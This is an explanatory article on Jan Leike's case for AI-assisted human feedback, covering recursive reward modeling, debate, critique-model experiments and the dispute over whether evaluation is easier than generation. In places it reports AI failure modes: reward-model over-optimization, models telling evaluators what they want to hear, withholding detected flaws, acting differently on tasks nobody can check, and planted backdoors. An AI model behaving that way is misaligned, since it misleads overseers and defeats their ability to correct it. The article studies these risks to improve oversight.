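# Jan Leike's case for AI-assisted human feedback and scalable oversight

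## The problem with human feedback and the idea of recursive reward modeling, 2018 to early 2022

Jan Leike is an AI alignment researcher, which means he works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he spent four years at DeepMind and joined OpenAI in early 2021. He now works at Anthropic.

Since 2022, Leike has argued in his Substack newsletter, "Musings on the Alignment Problem", that people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard to judge alone if other AI systems help them. He starts from a weakness in a training method he helped develop.

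### Where human feedback runs out

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, but for most useful tasks nobody can write down a formula for that reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which Leike co-wrote, derived the reward from human judgments instead. A person compares two samples of the system's behavior and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the system. This saves labor because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and it would be too expensive to have people score all of it.

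The same method works on language models with relatively little human feedback. In a later Substack post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, used about 50,000 human comparisons. The quantity of feedback is therefore not the main worry.

A reward model learns what people approve of, and people approve of some things by mistake. If a rater overlooks a bug in a long program, the buggy program gets the same score as a sound one, so training does not favor the sound one. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, from August 2022, describes this as a "fundamental limitation" of RLHF. Models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear, and nobody would notice on tasks such as finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper.

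A related failure, over-optimization, is easier to repair. It occurs when an agent pursues a proxy so hard that its measured performance improves while its real performance gets worse. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers froze a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its true game score plummeted. Leike and colleagues favor collecting feedback throughout training, so that a person can mark down each loophole as the agent finds it. But if raters can't recognize a loophole, more feedback only trains the reward model to copy their error more exactly.

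In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) drew the problem as a graph of AI progress and task difficulty. As AI progresses, the difficulty of the tasks it takes on rises, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays flat. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the two lines cross.

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that try to give AI systems reliable feedback on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. The term comes from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, which used it for the narrower problem of training an agent when human feedback is sparse. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer the name "amplified oversight".

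### How recursive reward modeling works

The 2018 paper, which Leike wrote at DeepMind, contains the method at the center of his later argument. Recursive reward modeling (RRM) applies reward modeling to the job of helping with evaluation, and then does so again:

1. People train an agent, A₁, with ordinary reward modeling, on a job they can judge for themselves.
2. A₁ helps them judge the work of a new agent, A₂, on a harder job. They train A₂ on the judgments they reach with that help.
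3. A₂ helps them judge A₃, and so on up.

Every agent below the top level learns to help the person giving feedback. It might find relevant information, summarize large amounts of data or solve a sub-problem. Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so an assistant summarizes the plot, checks the grammar, traces how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is smaller than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so people can train the assistant in the ordinary way.

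Leike has also given a formal example with just two agents. Its numbering runs opposite to the paper's: here A1 does the main task and A2 helps. A1 proposes a plan, x. A2 proposes the largest weakness in the plan, y. A person decides whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is, and judges the plan in that light. Write φ(x, y) for the verdict, and suppose for simplicity that it is either true (the plan passes) or false. A1 wins if φ(x, y) is true, and A2 wins if it is false. A1's objective is then

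∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

or in words: there is a plan x such that, whatever weakness y A2 brings up, the plan still passes. A2's objective is the negation of this. Under plain reward modeling the formula would be only ∃x φ(x), a plan that gets past a person looking at it alone.

Both the gain and the risk come from the ∀y. The person no longer has to find the flaw, only to recognize it when A2 points it out. But the formula covers every possible weakness, and a real A2 can name only the ones it finds, so if A2 is a poor critic, its failure to find a flaw is little evidence that the plan is good.

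Higher levels add more quantifiers. In the 2023 talk, Leike explained the levels using the example of a language model that writes a codebase. Level one contains the tasks that people can reliably evaluate by themselves, for which RLHF is enough. Writing the codebase belongs on level two because nobody can find all the bugs unaided, but a person can confirm a bug once an assistant has pointed to the line and the input that triggers it. Sometimes proving that a bug exists takes a complicated test case, which may itself contain mistakes. The person then needs another assistant to check the test case, which moves the task up to level three.

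Leike applied the same levels to alignment research. With level two, people could get all the research that has no flaws they would confirm when shown them. Level three adds research to which every objection has a flaw that people can check. He agreed with a listener that level two alone "would get us very far".

### What has to hold

Leike and colleagues called the recursion a research direction and warned readers not to take it for a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They considered only the case of one agent and one user, and set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow.

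Their proposal rests on two stated assumptions: that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The second became the most disputed part of Leike's case. The recursion also requires each assistant's job to be simpler and narrower than the job it helps to judge, or the chain never reaches anything that a person can check. Together, the assistants must cover every aspect of the work. If the evaluation of a novel leaves out the dialogue, the new agent can write poor dialogue without penalty. To catch such gaps, the paper suggests having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for what the proposal omits.

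A mistake by A₁ distorts the feedback that trains A₂, which then helps train A₃. Leike and colleagues left open whether such mistakes would grow or shrink from step to step. If the mistakes were bounded, and reward modeling produced an aligned agent at each step, one could argue that the whole series is aligned, much as mathematicians use induction to prove a statement about all the natural numbers. These conditions matter a great deal because the assistants take over more of the evaluation from the person at each step.

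By 2023 Leike thought the core difficulty was knowing when to trust the assistant. From level three up, the assistant does work that people cannot check directly. He worried that a system might be better than its trainers at telling which level a task is on. Such a system could recognize a level-four task inside a level-three training setup and behave in any way, since nobody could catch it. "I don't know how we would really do that", he told the audience about sorting tasks into levels.

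### Debate and iterated amplification

Two closely related proposals appeared in the same year as RRM. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines debate as a game in which two agents answer the same question and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge assesses only the single line of argument that two strong opponents choose to contest, rather than every consideration about Alaska and Bali.

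Each extra statement adds a quantifier, just as each extra level does in RRM, and Leike and colleagues credit the analogy to Irving's paper. For example, debate lets a weak judge check a claim about how many primes there are below some enormous number. One agent states the total and the count in each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the opponent says which. They keep halving the range until one number remains, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play and polynomially many steps, a judge limited to polynomial-time checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

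They presented this only as an analogy. With human judges, debate depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which has to be tested by experiment. In their first experiment, agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier that acted as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, but because the judge was a program, the result is little evidence about human judges. Leike and colleagues asked whether the claim holds for statements that nobody can easily fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters more persuasive than themselves. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) offers a formal analysis of the game, which the 2018 paper lacked.

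Leike's example of a plan and its largest weakness is very nearly a two-move debate, and he has noted the similarity. He says the differences between RRM and debate are practical: in RRM the person stays closer to the process, verdicts need not be win or lose, and the agents can do things other than exchange text. An assistant can also help without opposing anyone, for instance by writing a summary.

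Leike and colleagues class recursive reward modeling (RRM) as an instance of iterated amplification, a framework proposed by Paul Christiano and others. In iterated amplification, people break a hard problem into parts that AI systems can help with, train a stronger system on the result, and repeat. RRM uses reward modeling where other versions use imitation or supervised learning.

One of those other versions trains a model to imitate an expert's reasoning, and readers have mistaken it for RRM. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, such a model would split the task into smaller questions, such as what the population is, how many pineapples an average Dane eats in a year and how long people store them, and then combine the answers. In RRM, Leike points out, the agent doing the task does not have to break it down. It pursues its objective in whatever way works, and only the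 evaluation is broken down. Leike and colleagues thought that imitated reasoning would probably be easier to interpret and trust, but they doubted that it would perform as well, since its performance depends on how well the expert reasons.

### Summarizing whole books, 2021

The first large trial came in September 2021, when Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarize entire novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). Leike and Christiano managed the team. OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), which Leike co-wrote, presented it as the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. The task is a good test because people would normally have to read a whole novel to judge a summary of it, and collecting data that way would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point.

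GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a fixed algorithm cut each book into chunks. The model summarized the chunks, then summarized runs of those summaries, until a single summary covered the book. Labelers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. Later they compared pairs of its outputs, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. The AI assistance consisted of the lower-level summaries, which labelers read instead of the book when they judged the higher-level summary made from them.

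For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training. Two labelers read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, which OpenAI described as similar to the average human-written summary, and more than 15% got a 5. The model's summaries often read like a list of events and were, on average, still significantly worse than those written by people.

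The trial also gave a partial, discouraging answer to the question about accumulating errors. Summaries of whole books got significantly lower ratings than the output of any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to accumulated mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeler one level up would have seen the summary and not the scene, so a mistake like this can pass into higher-level summaries unnoticed. Training on the upper levels did not help either. A model trained on only the opening stretch of each book, typically 10 to 13 chunks and the step that merged them, did about as well as one trained on all levels.

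It is debatable how far this was a test of RRM. Wu and colleagues say it counts as a form of RRM if one takes the purpose of the lower-level summaries to be helping people evaluate the higher-level ones. But the model also used the lower-level summaries as input for writing the higher-level ones, so the procedure broke up the work as well as the evaluation. By Leike's own distinction, that puts it closer to other kinds of amplification, and Wu and colleagues also describe it as an instance of iterated amplification. Their main results measure the quality of the summaries and don't show how much more accurately people judge with help than without it. OpenAI studied that question the following year in experiments with written critiques.

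### The first Substack post

Leike made the public case for the approach in "Why I'm excited about AI-assisted human feedback", the first post in a Substack sequence on the alignment approach he was then most excited about. *Lessons from Jan Leike*, a collection of quotations, dates the post to March 2022. In his link post on the forum LessWrong, Leike described it as an argument for recursive reward modeling and an account of the problem the method addresses, scaling RLHF to tasks that are hard to evaluate. The idea was already more than three years old, but the sequence gave it a new goal. In the second post, Leike argued that researchers can succeed by building a system that lets them bootstrap better alignment techniques, which is less ambitious than solving alignment once and for all.

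## Experiments with models that write critiques, 2022 to 2025

Recursive reward modeling (RRM) starts with an assistant whose work people can judge for themselves. In June 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike, built one by training language models to write critiques, which are statements of what is wrong with an answer. They also measured how much it helped (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*).

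### Critiques of summaries

The task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the narrator describes life under "king Steve", and the answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. In a critique, a labeler points out that the story is set in the video game Minecraft.

Saunders and colleagues trained the models in rounds, without reinforcement learning. Labelers first wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 texts, and a model learned to imitate the summaries. Labelers then wrote critiques of that model's output, and a new model learned to imitate those as well. In the last round, labelers judged whether the model's critiques were helpful. The final model could write a summary, predict whether a summary had a flaw, write a critique and predict whether a critique would be helpful. Because one model learned all these tasks together,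 it should have had the same knowledge when writing critiques as when writing summaries.

To measure how much the critiques helped, the team asked labelers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques from the model, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was, and could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. The summaries came from the model, from labelers who did the task honestly, and from labelers who deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

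With the model's critiques, labelers found about 50% more flaws. They took most of these directly from the model and edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. They found more flaws at every level of severity, with the largest increase in minor ones. Working alone, labelers found something wrong with 54% of the model's summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found something wrong with 78%, and the average rating fell to 4.9. Critiques did not save time in an earlier trial, where labelers spent about 6.3 minutes on a summary whether they saw eight critiques or none.

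The count of flaws would also rise if labelers accepted bad critiques. The planted flaws were a check on this, because the people who planted them knew what was wrong. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The people who planted the flaws also checked the labelers' other critiques, and judged 73% of those made without help to be valid, compared with 71% of those made with it. The critiques were therefore about as reliable with help as without, though more than a quarter were invalid either way.

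An appendix reports a less favorable result. The team had first tried using critiques to help labelers choose the better of two answers, the kind of judgment that reward models usually learn from. They treated the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the truth. By that standard, critiques written by people made a single labeler significantly more accurate, but the gain from the model's critiques was within noise. The standard is harsh because a labeler who notices a flaw that the five missed counts as wrong. Even so, this was the closest the team came to measuring whether critiques improve the training signal. They dropped the experiment because it needed too much labeling, and they did not train a model on assisted judgments.

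The task was also easy. People need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), so the experiment could not show what happens when the work is too hard for a person to evaluate. The critique model had also learned from the same pool of labelers that it later assisted. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that they were in effect using the model to make their labelers more careful. That is useful, but RRM needs assistants that help people judge work they could not judge just by being careful. One researcher who had previously worked with the team thought the experiment was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting. He found it promising but not yet convincing evidence that the approach would work in practice.

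### What a model can detect and what it can explain

An assistant that can tell an answer is bad, but not why, gives a person nothing to check. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model: generating answers (G), discriminating good answers from flawed ones (D), and critiquing them (C). They put all three on one scale by asking how good the model's answers are when each ability is used to select them:

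- **G** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **D** is the average quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one that it scores as less likely to have a flaw.
- **C** is the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

Each gap is a difference between two of these numbers. The generator-discriminator gap, D − G, measures how well the model can tell when its own answers are poor. The generator-critique gap, C − G, measures how much its critiques help a person pick out the better answer. The discriminator-critique (DC) gap, D − C, is the part of the model's ability to detect flaws that does not reach the person as a critique. (Saunders and colleagues call it the "CD gap"; Leike reverses the letters.)

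Suppose a model writes two summaries for each of 100 questions, and in every pair one summary is sound and the other flawed. The results might look like this:

| Ability | What picks the summary | Sound summaries picked |
|---|---|---|
| Generating (G) | Chance | 50 |
| Discriminating (D) | The model's own flaw score | 80 |
| Critiquing (C) | A person's verdict on the critiques | 70 |

The generator-discriminator gap is 30 points, the generator-critique gap is 20, and the discriminator-critique gap is 80 − 70 = 10. In at least ten pairs, the model scored the sound summary higher, but its critiques did not lead the person to choose it. If people trained the model on their own verdicts, a flawed summary could earn the reward in those cases even though the model could detect the flaw.

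On the summarization task, the DC gap was positive and stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. The team also found that larger models are better at critiquing their own answers, even though those answers have subtler flaws. The gap persisted because larger models also got better at detecting flaws. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer instead of one helped, but the results still seemed to fall short of the model's own flaw score.

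The team also tried artificial tasks, where a program can check every answer and critique. The DC gap was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and for multiple-choice reading questions. It can be negative because a person or program checks each critique when measuring C, so the model gets credit for a lucky guess. The gap may have shrunk as models grew on most of the artificial tasks, but the reading questions showed the opposite trend. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps depend on the task and that it was unclear whether anyone could close the DC gap in general.

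A positive gap can occur even if a model is not hiding anything. For example, the discriminator might recognize a careless labeler's writing style and rate the summary lower without identifying any flaw in it, which would leave nothing to put in a critique.

Another test concerned the simplest form of debate, an answer followed by one critique. The team paired honest summaries with misleading ones and compared two signals for identifying the honest one, the model's direct estimate that a summary had a flaw and its estimate of how helpful its best critique of that summary was. The direct estimate did better no matter how many critiques the model could choose from. The team took this as a sign that two-step debate would work less well than ordinary RLHF on this task, though they expected debate to be more useful where people's direct judgments are biased.

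In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that the results had raised his optimism about RRM "a lot", because a model that was not superhuman had helped people with a task they did not find hard. He acknowledged that the labelers might not have been very careful. He called the DC gap "surprisingly small" and saw it as the best available measure of how well researchers can elicit latent knowledge, meaning information a model has but does not report. His team had since struggled to produce a clear example of this problem, even on a code dataset they built to find one. But he was worried that the gap did not shrink as models got larger. RRM relies on assistants improving along with the systems they help to judge, and a constant gap means that people will still miss some flaws the assistant can detect, however capable it becomes.

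### Critics for code, 2024

Two years later, OpenAI repeated the experiment on harder material. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), again including Leike, trained a GPT-4-family model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. This time they trained the critic with RLHF, using contractors' comparisons of critiques.

Critiques of code are hard to judge without knowing where the bugs are. The team therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, the contractors checked that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

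McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on inserted bugs and on natural ones that ChatGPT had produced. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the critic caught substantially more of the bugs. On natural bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques in 63% of cases. A person had already caught every bug in the natural set, which favored the human reviewers but left the critic untested on errors that everyone had missed. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' weaker results mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries and to the difficulty of the bugs.

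CriticGPT also invented problems and raised trivial ones, less often than ChatGPT did but far more often than people did. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. A search procedure let the team choose longer critiques with more real and invented bugs or shorter ones with fewer of both, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports something similar for scientific papers, which are closer to the research that Leike wants AI to do. Three AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but their points were correct less often, by 6 to 10 percentage points.

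People working with CriticGPT started from a draft critique that it had written and could change anything in it. Their critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and their assessments were better 60% of the time, according to OpenAI figures in The Decoder's *CriticGPT*. They caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, but they reported fewer invented ones. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. This fits the role that RRM gives to people, but it also means that they were unlikely to catch bugs the critic had missed.

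The team then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered "flawless" ratings that much only 6% of the time. The comparison suggests that many errors had slipped into the data, but it mixes two effects, because the critic selected which answers to send back and its critiques may have convinced some reviewers of problems that were not there.

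McAleese and colleagues did not test directly whether feedback from assisted contractors produces better models. That would have meant training one model on assisted feedback and another on unassisted feedback, then comparing the code they write, which they considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but noted that this could fail if critics introduce consistent errors of their own. They also tested only the first step of RRM, on short pieces of code, and did not know whether critiques could support further steps.

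Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that a model now reviews every change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. These reactions show that developers find the reviews useful, but they don't measure how many bugs both the model and the developer miss.

### Whether help makes raters more accurate

An AI assistant can help people find more flaws and still lead them to the wrong verdict if they trust it too much and adopt its mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI rater that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 80.6%.

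The AI rater judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, people were more accurate than the AI (71.3% versus 60.5%). Giving only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the low-confidence sentences. Compared with unaided raters, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better where the AI was right but significantly worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Showing raters two opposing arguments, a rough version of debate, made no significant difference. Only a list of search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, significantly raised overall accuracy. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not measurably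 lower it where the AI was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%.

Part of that last gain may have come from practice, because the same pool of raters gave the unassisted ratings first and the assisted ones later. In a final round, more experienced raters made their judgments without any help and, in combination with the AI, scored 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

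A critique differs somewhat from these forms of help. It asserts that something is wrong, as a verdict does, but it can also direct a person to a passage or a line of code to check. The DeepMind results suggest that giving people something they can check helps them, while the assertion carries the risk. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a trial consistent with this. Reviewers checked whether court filings met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. An assistant that cited the documents improved their accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time per requirement by more than 25%.

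Jain also led two broader studies in 2026, with less encouraging results. Both tested assistants that propose answers, so they are only indirect evidence about critiques. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions it had low confidence on. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. But accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

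Xu and colleagues also had the AI divide each question into smaller ones and hand the least certain of them to a person. This is close to how RRM breaks up an evaluation. It helped with long texts and fact-checking, but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the assistant produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI was being deceptive. Leike and his co-authors had warned of this kind of gap in coverage in 2018.

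The largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI systems and possibly unsafe plans for AI agents. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% when they saw up to three candidate answers with reasons, and 64.5% when the AI divided up the task and filled in the parts it was confident about.

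When the AI was wrong, the differences were larger than in these averages. People who saw the candidate answers were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people working alone. Accuracy was similarly lower when the task was divided up, at 21.8% compared with 36.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not establish that the help caused the drop. But the pattern matches the over-reliance in the earlier studies, and it appears where oversight most needs an independent opinion. People working alone correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help.

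## The claim that evaluation is easier than generation, and the dispute over it

### An automated alignment researcher as the goal

Leike set the goal for AI-assisted feedback in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the second post in his 2022 Substack sequence. He argued that people may not be able to find a permanent solution to alignment by themselves. He proposed first building a "minimal viable product", an AI system capable and aligned enough to speed up the work of aligning its more capable successors. He later called this system an automated alignment researcher.

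Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many more things at once. Leike asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of 1,000,000. At the time, alignment teams had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and automation would let them turn computing power into research.

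The system would not have to be fully aligned either. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, from December 2022, Leike listed things it could do without, including an internet connection, persistent memory and long-term goals of its own. It could even fail to mention flaws it knew about (a DC gap), as long as people had another way to find them. It could be expensive to run, since it would not compete with other products. But its research would shape the next generation of AI systems, and a misaligned system could use that influence to gain power over people. Leike therefore wanted people to mistrust the system and discard any work they could not rigorously evaluate.

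The plan needs people who can recognize good research, since ideas are useless if nobody can pick out the good ones. Leike thought the same was true of research by humans, because if people can't tell whether an alignment proposal is good, even with AI help, then a person who finds a solution won't be able to convince anyone to use it. One sympathetic commenter on LessWrong concluded that researchers should keep doing alignment work themselves, partly to learn what progress looks like before they try to train a machine to make it.

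Leike also addressed the worry that a system able to do alignment research could speed up AI research in general, since the daily work is much the same. He replied that other people would automate machine-learning research anyway. Once that happened, a lab could shift computing power to alignment whenever its methods fell short, which is easier than asking people to stop work they are excited about. This assumes that the lab would choose to shift the computing power.

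### The case by domain

In the December post, Leike defended the principle that evaluation is easier than generation with examples from many fields. The most exact example comes from computer science. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, in which case some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an everyday example. Leike's example of a safe and useful AI researcher is a system that proves theorems, with a simple program that checks every proof. People would still have to decide which theorems matter for alignment.

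This formal argument covers less than it may seem to. An NP problem asks whether something exists, such as a completed grid or a bug, and one example proves that it does. "This plan has no serious flaw" is a claim about every possible flaw, so no single example can establish it. Even if P and NP differ, such claims may be very hard to check. In RRM, the assistant is supposed to address this difficulty by pointing out flaws.

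Leike's other examples are less formal. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a chess or soccer match even if they could never play at that level. Buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers spend much less time judging employees' work than the employees spend doing it. If these judgments were no better than chance, Leike argued, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

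This list reflects a selection effect. Leike says that a sport is worth watching only if the audience can follow who is winning. Markets, too, work best for products that buyers can judge. He notes that nutritional supplements often lack the ingredients or benefits their makers claim, because testing them takes expensive lab equipment. The examples show that evaluation is easier than generation in many activities that people have organized around being able to evaluate them, but nobody has selected alignment research that way.

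In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano considers solutions generally easy to verify. Wentworth disagrees, and says that most of their other differences about AI follow from this one, since people can safely delegate almost anything if verification is easy.

Leike granted several exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is genuine. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Inputs designed to mislead may also be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For instance, someone can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who doesn't know this would find nothing wrong with the training code.

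He was also unsure how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. Wei points out that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, while anyone can quickly check that the site works. But checking the site means running the code, which is unsafe if the code may contain an attack, and a site can work perfectly while hiding one. Leike wrote that it might then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. He cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether any given program has a particular property of behavior. He concluded that the examples do not prove the principle for alignment research but point "very heavily" toward it.

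### The evidence from peer review

Academic research is the closest of Leike's examples to the work he wants to automate. He estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each). Yet he reported that review committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting papers as "orals" or "spotlights", the categories for highlighted work. He called this "an incredibly high agreement rate".

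Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment that produced the 77% figure in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. As program chairs of NeurIPS 2021, they sent a random 10% of submissions to two independent committees without telling either one. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0%.

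But conferences reject most papers, so two committees would often agree even if they chose at random. These committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree on 64.9% of papers (0.227² for both accepting plus 0.773² for both rejecting). The observed 77% is only 12 points higher, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. It also includes, as agreements, 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those, agreement is 73%, compared with 61% by chance.

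Leike also compared the 77% with the 70–80% agreement among OpenAI's labelers. If those labelers were choosing the better of two answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so their agreement would be further above chance than that of the NeurIPS committees.

The 94% figure is weaker evidence still. Across all the pairs, the first committees chose 29 papers as orals or spotlights and the second committees chose 25, with only three papers in common. Most of the agreement was over papers that neither committee chose. Choosing papers at random at the same rates would also produce about 94% agreement.

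For Leike's plan, it matters more what happens to the papers that a committee accepts. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the other committee would have rejected about half of them, much as in a smaller NeurIPS experiment in 2014. They also calculated how this would change if the conference were more or less selective:

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Improvement over chance |
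|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| Actual decisions, minus the weakest accepted papers | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual decisions, plus the strongest rejected papers | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

As committees become more selective, their choices come closer to chance. This is a problem for the idea of picking the best of 1,000,000 proposals, which is far more selective than any conference. The top row probably overstates the effect, since the choice of orals and spotlights also depends on how much a paper would interest a broad audience.

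Some of the disagreement is harmless. When the program chairs asked the committees' senior members about the split decisions, 48% of the responses said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The level of noise does not seem unique to these committees. *The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates the noise in reviews at another conference, ICLR, includes a simulation that closely matches the 2021 NeurIPS figure.

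The experiment does show that reviewers do better than chance with about a hundredth of the effort that went into the papers. It doesn't show that they are right, because two committees can make the same mistake. Leike acknowledged doubts about whether NeurIPS papers advance science and limited his claim to "the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS". But a paper succeeds at that task if reviewers approve it, whereas an automated alignment researcher has to produce work that is correct.

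### Proposals that persuade and proposals that are true

LessWrong commenters also debated approval and correctness at length in response to *A minimal viable product for alignment*. One critic argued that if researchers optimize for alignment strategies that look promising to a reviewer, they automatically also reward strategies that fool the reviewer. On this view, evaluation is no easier than generation, because over-optimization is the main problem.

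A defender of the plan replied that this depends on the field. The defender said that in mathematics, physics and computer science, it is much easier to recognize a good answer than to find one, and that alignment probably falls somewhere between those fields and fields that rest on complicated judgments. The critic answered that evaluation is easy in those sciences because they have precise, robust definitions of what they study, and that alignment has no such definitions yet. The defender thought that recognizing a robust definition, even if difficult, would be easier than inventing one.

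Another commenter put the objection in numbers. There are 2^10,000 possible texts that are 10,000 bits long, and perhaps 2^1,000 of them are coherent English. Suppose 2^200 of those are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 are proposals that would work. The share of promising proposals that work is then 2^100 ÷ 2^200 = 2^−100, or less than one in a million trillion trillion. Each bit of selection halves the set, so finding a proposal that works takes another 100 bits. Selecting further for what looks promising cannot provide those bits, because all 2^200 proposals already look promising.

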